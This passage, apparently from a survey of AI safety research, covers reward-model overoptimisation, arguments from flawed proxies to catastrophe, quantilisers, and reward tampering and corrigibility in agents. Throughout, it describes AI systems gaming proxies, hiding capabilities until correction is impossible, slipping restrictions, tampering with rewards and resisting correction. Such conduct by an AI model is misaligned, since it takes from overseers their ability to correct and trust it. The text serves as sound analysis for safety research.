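Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty enough can make the expected true value as high as one likes. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two publicly available reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model. Using the best text they found for 1 percent of answers would have produced a divergence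 of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of all possible texts, but heavy tails did not seem to be the main problem.

If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, optimisation should not make things worse, yet earlier experiments had found that it did. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors are not independent. For example, a proxy might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make random errors about mediocre ones. Even if these errors are light-tailed and average zero, the highest scores still come mostly from mediocre answers that happened to get a large positive error, so strict selection ends up with mediocre answers.

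### Proxies that leave something out

All of these models assume errors and calculate the consequences. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a proxy might become harmful without any random error. People care about more things than a proxy includes, and many of those things compete for the same resources.

Suppose people value two goods, in amounts $x$ and $y$, and their total benefit is $U = \ln x + \ln y$. The logarithms mean that an extra unit of a good is worth less the more of it people already have. The two goods share 10 units of resources, so $x + y = 10$. The system's proxy is $x$ alone.

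| Proxy $x$ | Omitted good $y$ | Benefit $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

As $x$ rises from 1 to 5, the benefit rises too, and someone who had seen only that range would consider $x$ an excellent proxy. Beyond 5, the loss from reducing $y$ outweighs the gain from each further unit of $x$. At $x = 9$ the benefit is back to its level at $x = 1$, and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The decline gets steeper because the last units of $y$ are worth the most to people and are just as useful to the system as any other resources.

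Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever, and the proxy includes only some. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could score higher by reducing a missing attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

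That isn't always bad, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. Suppose that, for every level of benefit, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Then optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the benefit below any chosen level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough. Loosely, the condition on feasible states means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Without this condition, the guarantee fails for at least some proxies. The example above satisfies it if one measures the two goods by their logarithms.

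How bad the outcome gets in practice depends mostly on the second condition. If a law or a physical limit kept $y$ from falling below 1, the system would have to stop at $x = 9$, where people are as well off as they were at $x = 1$. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises the proxy as far as possible and that nobody changes it. The result doesn't depend on how the system optimises, so a more careful algorithm would not avoid the problem.

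Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers include only those in the proxy. In a simulation, overall benefit rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes.

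One proposed remedy is to make the system leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what to leave alone. Another is to keep changing the proxy, with people rewarding whatever they currently care about most and reconsidering at regular intervals. In the example, they would reward $x$ until it reached 5 and then stop. This provably helps if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe dispute the last assumption.

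Adding something to a proxy can have effects as large as omitting something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards the right goal but also gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, something an agent brings about because it helps to achieve something else. In the main example, achieving the real goal brings a large reward $M$, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can try again. Staying at the instrumental goal earns it an average of $M/20$, which is more than it would average by pursuing the real goal. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays there and never achieves the real goal.

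### Overoptimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured how these effects combine in language models. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

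They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

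where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question and then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

The decline can't be due only to regressional Goodhart with normal errors, because then the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the answers the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

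Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that the model reached at a given distance. It only had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated the effect of regularly training a new proxy on fresh feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, $k$ rounds add an amount proportional to $\log k$ to the gold score, so going from 10 rounds to 20 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

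One result seems to count against the idea that more capable systems exploit their proxies more. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. But Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, both small by later standards.

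### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, carried out a larger version of the experiment to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in 2022, and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

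$$\sqrt{\min\{\log N, K\}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The formula fitted their results very well, for proxies of different sizes and for both accurate and noisy preferences.

More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log N$ and raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. To explain this, Aouad and colleagues compare training to picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution. The best of $k$ draws is on average about $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement takes many more draws, and the comparisons cover at most $2N$ answers. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log N$, more optimisation brings no gain and risks making the answers worse. Developers could use this to decide when to stop optimising, at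 least where the simplified model holds.

A model trained for legal reasoning got worse much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007, so only an extremely tight limit on it would have prevented the loss. In a before-and-after comparison on 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so someone who judged them by how professional they looked would have thought the model had improved.

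The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports overoptimisation across several training methods and in systems that only choose among a model's answers. Its conclusion that too much training on any flawed score will eventually reduce quality is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. The proxy's scores are always wrong, but it ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. According to the same paper, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that the true reward can follow at least four patterns when a system selects among answers: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

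Sometimes the score rises while quality stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recounts another case, in which a change to a model's prompt raised a score for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent because the model began to mimic the expected wording. The model's actual task was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at that.

An imperfect proxy becomes harmful under strong optimisation only if it has a particular kind of flaw, such as having errors that are largest for bad outcomes or omitting something that competes for resources. Such flaws are probably common in proxies for anything as complicated as human welfare, because nobody can list everything that people value, and most of it takes resources. How much people lose also depends on how far the omitted things can fall and whether anyone intervenes.

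Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough to do so. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, and warned that the smooth trends measured in weaker models might then no longer predict what happens.

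## From a failed proxy to a catastrophe

When Gao and colleagues optimised a language model too hard against a proxy, the result was worse text. For the same kind of failure to end in human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, four premises have to be true:

1. The proxy omits something essential to human life.
2. The system optimises hard enough to leave the range in which the proxy works.
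3. The system's actions reach the resources on which the omitted thing depends.
4. Nobody corrects the system in time.

A system that runs all the farms on a continent might be rewarded for tonnes of grain, a proxy that leaves out drinking water. At first, growing more grain helps people eat better. Eventually the only way to grow still more is to divert the rivers that supply the cities, which the system can do because it operates the sluices. If engineers take back the sluices within a day, the harm to the cities is small. If nobody can, people die of thirst while the granaries are full. All four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time, and the damage also has to be worldwide to count as a catastrophe.

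### Russell on unconstrained variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short version of this argument in a comment on the website Edge.org. It starts from two premises, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces. The first is that a system's objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

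Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, then considers a system that optimises a function of $n$ variables when its objective depends on only $k$ of them. It "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. In the farming example, the water level in the rivers is such a variable. The system picks whatever level gives the most grain, so if every extra litre helps the crops, it drains the rivers completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved that, under certain conditions, the omitted variables must end up at their minimum.

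Some writers think even Russell's "often" is too strong. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim for systems that push some quantity to unusual levels, but notes that it might not hold if the objective only requires plausible values. An ordinary harvest may need only an ordinary amount of water. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. A system that isn't sure how crops respond to flooding might well irrigate moderately. But it would be cautious only about extremes that might reduce the harvest, and draining a city's reservoir need not be one of them.

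### Perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the same argument at greater length. John Danaher quotes its main examples in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They illustrate what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves its goal by a method its programmers would have rejected if they had thought of it. A system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Each correction still leaves the methods that nobody has thought of.

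A better goal would help somewhat. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) points out that paralysed smiles would be very unlikely to satisfy the kind of measure psychologists use, which counts several components of well-being. It adds that even such a goal could have perverse solutions.

Bostrom accepts that such an intelligent machine would know what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would use this knowledge only as a means, for instance to appear obedient. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think this argument assumes a particular style of AI. The objection has some force, because developers now train language models largely on human judgments rather than on a literal phrase such as "make us smile". The proxy is then human approval, which is harder to satisfy in absurd ways, but a system can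 still win approval it doesn't deserve.

Bostrom also describes a kind of failure called infrastructure profusion, in which a system with a harmless-looking goal turns a huge share of the available resources into equipment for pursuing it. One such system makes as many paperclips as it can. Another converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* tentatively traces the Riemann example to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

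Unlike a paralysed face, a paperclip or a proof is not harmful in itself. In infrastructure profusion, people die because the system uses the matter and energy they live on. Bostrom therefore needs the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Betz (2017) lists this premise separately when reconstructing the argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. It is a claim about capability, so experiments on how proxies fail cannot support it.

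### Testing the boat against the premises

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the extreme version of the argument as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a model or test environment would have to contain for people to learn much about the argument from it. One of the environments they consider is CoastRunners, the game with the circling boat.

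The boat example satisfies the premise about omission only on a small scale. The score left out finishing the race, which mattered to OpenAI's researchers but which nobody needs to survive. The example does satisfy the premise about optimisation. Training led the boat to a lagoon where it could score points without progressing through the race, and Kovarik and colleagues count this as a limited case of an environment behaving in a way its designer did not know about.

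The boat does not satisfy the premise about reach, because its actions are steering movements whose effects stay within the game. Kovarik and colleagues remark that one could interpret a crash as the death of the boat's captain, but nothing in the game represents human extinction. The boat also cannot dismantle the game for materials, whereas a system in the real world can modify or dismantle almost anything.

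The boat example also doesn't satisfy the premise about correction. Researchers can stop the game, change the reward and start again, and the boat cannot prevent this by steering. Training the same boat a thousand times longer would at most make it better at circling. Harder optimisation makes a system more dangerous only if the system's actions can affect something that matters.

This limits what games can teach us about the full argument. According to Kovarik and colleagues, an informative model would need human concerns that are hard to define, an environment that the agent can take apart, outcomes that represent extinction, and some way for the agent to get around restrictions. Their example of the last is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot that the order does not cover, rub out the chalk, or find a trick that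 nobody foresaw.

Each of these features makes a model harder to analyse. The real world has all of them, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it, and experiments with systems powerful enough to settle the question might carry the risk they were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if there is one. A sceptic could fairly reply that the same is true of many imaginary dangers. Kovarik and colleagues do allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each separately, as the experiments on proxies already do for one part.

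### Christiano's gradual version

Russell and Bostrom describe a single powerful system. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, thinks failure will probably look different. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world in which many systems pursue measurable goals for companies, governments and individuals, and people slowly lose the ability to achieve goals that can't be measured.

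The mechanism depends on trial and error. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If they instead want to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error doesn't help, because no quick result shows whether they succeeded. The same difference exists between other goals, for example reducing reported crimes and reducing actual crimes. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try vastly more strategies than people can.

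Christiano's examples begin with proxies that work. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by policing better and later by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect.

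For a while people notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs unaided, so they hand the task to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Eventually the systems being repaired work against large-scale repairs. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

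No single event marks the failure. People really do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well, partly because people rely on many of the same proxies to notice problems. Citizens judge a police force by crime figures and complaints, so a system that learns to manipulate these improves its score and hides the evidence that something is wrong.

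In this version, the proxies omit what people need to stay in control, above all an accurate picture of what is happening. As the systems optimize these proxies through ordinary institutions, humanity permanently loses control but does not necessarily go extinct. The other half of Christiano's post adds systems that seek influence, which could turn the slow decline into a sudden collapse.

The least certain part of the argument is why people could not reverse course. Christiano concedes that the early stages look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could legitimately argue about whether the systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Societies have sometimes recovered from lobbying and corruption. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano answered that delegation on this scale is different. Once people have handed their work to the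 equivalent of 100 billion employees, they have no other way of getting it done, and the combined system is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. That is plausible for a world that has already delegated nearly everything, but the argument has to rely on competitive pressure to explain why people would go that far after seeing the earlier failures.

### Many proxies fail mildly

Some proxies lose their value under strong optimisation without becoming harmful, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models with independent errors. Badly built machines also often just don't work. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that the outcome depends largely on where the mistake is. A satellite navigation device that is wired wrongly probably won't start, but one given the wrong address will efficiently direct its user to the wrong place. A flawed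 objective resembles a wrong address, because the system remains just as competent at pursuing it.

The comparison explains why a flawed objective can be more dangerous than a broken part, but it does not show that most flawed objectives are deadly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more broadly that almost any goal, even a harmless one, could cause a catastrophe by leading to instrumental goals such as self-preservation and gaining power. If so, even a mildly flawed proxy could be dangerous, because the damage comes from how the system pursues its goal. The paper also says that adding a safety goal should work if that goal is perfectly specified. Otherwise, it says, the two goals will probably conflict, and the system will look for loopholes in the safety goal.

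Bostrom's thesis, as Betz reconstructs it, is that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. This requires bad failures to be common among the proxies that developers would actually use. One sufficiently powerful system with the wrong proxy would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but that supports only the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible.

### Optimisation can be limited

Bostrom argues that asking for a million paperclips, instead of as many as possible, might not prevent a catastrophe. A sensible agent would never be completely certain that it had made a million, because it could have miscounted. Making more, or building a bigger computer to check, would always slightly raise the probability of success. He adds that even if the programmers let the agent stop at a probability of 95 percent, nothing guarantees that it would get there by a method people would consider normal.

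Danaher reasonably responded, "I don't know what to make of all this". Bostrom shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest means, but not that an agent with a modest goal is likely to choose extravagant ones. Grace mentions in her notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve would make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile.

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, limit a system's search for actions instead of its goal. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

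Suppose that human traders might come up with any of 10,000 plans, all equally likely, and that only the plan with the highest expected profit would crash the market. A system that maximises expected profit chooses that plan every time. A system that imitates the traders, by picking a plan at random, chooses it one time in 10,000. A quantiliser set to the top 1 percent picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest expected profit, so it chooses the harmful plan one time in 100.

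The chance of a crash is now 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the risk of imitation but far below certainty. In general, a quantiliser that keeps the top fraction $f$ makes any plan at most $1/f$ times as likely as it was among the traders. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that if a designer limits how much more likely any plan may become, no other method achieves a higher expected score.

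This protection applies to one decision at a time. If the quantiliser makes 100 such independent decisions, the chance of at least one crash is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Keeping the top tenth instead would reduce this to about 10 percent, but would also lower profits. The protection also depends on disasters being rare among the plans people would come up with. If 100 of the 10,000 plans would crash the market and they were also the most profitable, the top 1 percent would consist entirely of plans that crash the market.

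*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward reached a chosen threshold. In the long run it does almost as well as possible, provided only a small fraction of states are corrupt. The method is better suited to a simulator than to a real continent, where visiting every state would include disastrous ones, such as the state in which the rivers are empty.

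*Embedded Agency* points out another weakness, which matters more for powerful systems: a quantiliser has no special reason to keep the restriction when it improves itself or builds new agents. A plan to build an unrestricted maximiser might rank among its best options. Quantilisers show that strong performance doesn't require unlimited optimisation, but people would still have to keep the limit in place.

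### Early failures get repaired

OpenAI's researchers could see the boat going in circles, and engineers generally find faults in testing and fix them. Bostrom responds with an example in which tests show nothing wrong. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do that by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. The more capable it gets, the better it behaves, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Up to that point, everyone involved had good evidence that making the AI smarter made it safer, and they were right.

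The example assumes that the AI discovers the electrodes only when it can already get away with using them, or that it hides the discovery until then. If capabilities grow gradually across many systems, a weaker one would probably try something similar first and fail visibly. An AI that hid its discovery would give no such warning, but this further assumes that the AI plans around being corrected. Christiano suggests that people could also miss the warning if they are good at fixing small failures, because they may then never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt more demanding precautions.

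### Trained systems may never optimise that hard

Kovarik and colleagues stress that their hypothesis implies actual extinction only if somebody builds an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, which may not be possible in practice. A much weaker system might never leave the range in which its proxy works, or might leave it only in ways that people can survive.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) offers a partial reply, because it extends the analysis of power-seeking beyond perfect optimisers to other decision rules, including quantilisers. In a simplified case, there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can reach three of them only by first acquiring a lot of money. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, the best one requires money three times out of four. A quantiliser that picks at random between the best two also needs money three times out of four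 on average. Optimising less thoroughly doesn't remove the tendency, because most of the available outcomes still require money.

However, developers train systems towards behaviour they find acceptable rather than choosing goals at random, and an agent that needs money may simply earn it. The result also doesn't show how much power a system would need before its pursuit of resources threatened everyone. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes for a given goal to cause undesirable outcomes, but they don't attempt that estimate.

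## How an agent can tamper with its own reward

The arguments of Russell, Bostrom and Christiano depend on a flaw in the proxy. Reward tampering can make even a perfect proxy fail, because the agent changes the process that measures or calculates it.

### Rats and the delusion box

The term wireheading goes back to experiments in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, kept pressing a lever that gave them only a brief pulse of current.

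The popular story that the rats pressed until they forgot to eat and sleep is truer of some rats than others. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had 24 hours. Because the researchers had installed the shortcut, the experiments show how strongly an animal can be drawn to a shortcut it has already used, but not whether it would look for one.

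In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which artificial agents would use such a shortcut. Their delusion box sits between an agent and the rest of the world and replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent chooses. The 2016 paper suggested using the box in experiments.

An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that the agent thinks the box exists with probability $p$, and that it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show full reward is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

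$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work, a probability of two thirds is enough to make tampering worthwhile. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. An agent that already earns full reward has nothing to gain from tampering.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a fixed goal can show itself observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had programmed itself. They recommend this design for general AI, although it isn't clear why an agent that cares only about knowledge would do anything else its owner needs.

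They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box provides full reward at every step, so the agent can lose only the ability to keep using it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends this reasoning to an agent that takes over to protect its tampering.

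### A model of tampering

The delusion box shows why an agent might tamper with its reward, but a designer also needs to know how to remove that incentive. Everitt and Hutter compare several designs in a common model, in a paper they revised with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in 2021.

The model includes both an intended reward function, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, and an implemented one, typically a program on a nearby computer. At time $t$, the agent receives $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ represents the implemented function at that time. The user wants the agent to maximise $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ represents the intended function. The user hopes the implemented function will come to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code and the user's feedback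 alone.

An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. In the 2021 version, this includes tampering with feedback. An agent tampers with the function's input if it changes, beyond the normal range, how the information that reaches the function relates to the world. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes a picture over its camera lens, but not if it turns its head, because that changes what the camera shows only within the normal range.

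To find out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper, Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the first action $A_1$ of a standard agent, two of the paths to the next reward are

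$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent can earn reward by changing the world (the left path) or by changing the function that assigns the reward (the right path).

An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path that follows the arrows, solid or dotted, from a decision to a reward. If every path from the variable to the reward runs through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to get better information from it. The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

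*MONA* (2025) applies the path rule to a newer training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from each action through later states to later rewards, so the agent may have a reason to influence those states and rewards. MONA removes these paths by training each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. A path from the action to the approval remains, so the agent may still have a reason to influence the approval through that action.

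### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter test each design on a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the implemented reward function initially, and mistakenly, gives 1 point per time step for each rock in the goal area and takes away 1 point for each diamond. Each of these two numbers is stored on its own tile, and the agent flips a number's sign by stepping on its tile. The user's tile is in the agent's way, but the agent can walk around it. If the agent passes over it, the user corrects both numbers.

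| In the goal area | Initial function | Intended function | Both numbers set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, whichever function assigns it, so its best strategy is to set both numbers to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, while the intended function would give it 0.

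Everitt and Hutter claim only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper. For example, an agent would gain nothing by tampering if the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a stronger result from a stronger assumption. If rewiring its reward gives an agent more at every step than any genuine reward could, then rewiring is the best choice whenever it is possible, whatever else the agent believes about the world. A designer could make this assumption false by giving the highest possible reward for doing the intended task, but an agent that sometimes fails at the task could still gain by tampering to get that reward every time.

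### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, proposed a remedy in 2007. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores the result with the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it therefore maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

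In the gridworld, such an agent has no reason to make diamonds valuable. Its current reward function subtracts a point for each diamond, so a future in which it has collected diamonds scores low, no matter how many points a changed function would award.

But the agent's behaviour can still change later. If the user corrects the numbers, the agent will from then on judge its plans by the corrected function and push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. That outcome is bad by the agent's present function, so an agent that takes such changes into account when it plans will walk around the user, leave the tiles alone and gather rocks.

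Removing the incentive to tamper for higher reward has therefore created an incentive to block correction. Everitt and Hutter's definition still counts this as tampering, because the agent violates the condition that it not avoid the user. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally protect their reward functions in this way. An agent has the same reason to do so whether its function is right or wrong. The protection is useful if the function is right, because the agent will also avoid changing it by accident, but harmful if the function is wrong.

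Everitt and Hutter prove that preserving the function is this agent's only instrumental goal for it, provided three assumptions hold:

- The implemented function does not directly affect the rest of the world. An agent might otherwise change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The function reveals nothing about how the world works. The agent might otherwise change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
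- Rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has later.

They admit that these may not fully hold in many settings, and that they would be easy to miss without drawing the diagram.

An agent can also score plans by its current reward function and ignore that the function may change. It plans as if it will always gather rocks, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It takes the direct route, the user corrects it, and it then gathers diamonds. This design doesn't need the assumption about what the function reveals, because the agent plans as if it will never observe later versions of the function.

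The agent is indifferent to correction, however. It gathers diamonds only because the user is in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to detour and would gather rocks until the user came to it. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that some existing algorithms may already lean one way or the other. Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available action will follow, may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may take them into account.

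Later work treats accepting updates and not seeking them as separate requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a test for whether a goal gives an agent a reason to change that goal. Suppose a changed goal could never be worth more to the agent than the old one. If the agent's best action would then be different, the prospect of gaining from a change was influencing its choice. The paper also examines whether any new agents the original agent has a reason to build would accept updates, because otherwise it could evade the requirement to accept updates by delegating to them.

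### Learning what the user intends

An agent that ignores future changes can't prepare for a correction that it could easily foresee. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider agents that expect to learn more about their reward function but can't influence what they will learn on average.

A direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward function without knowing what it is. It treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about that function. Faking the evidence would not help, because the intended function would stay the same. In the gridworld, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good and gathers them. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not revise its estimate based on what that source said.

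If assumptions like the three above hold for the user's feedback, a direct learner's only instrumental goal for that feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and Hutter note that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get better answers.

The harder problem is that the designer has to tell the agent how feedback relates to what the user intends. The agent can't learn this relation from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may again resist a valid correction, this time because it mistakenly treats the correction as uninformative.

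A counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty by maximising the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Suppose this policy in the gridworld is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have set the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the user gains it nothing, because the manipulation would not have happened under the harmless policy.

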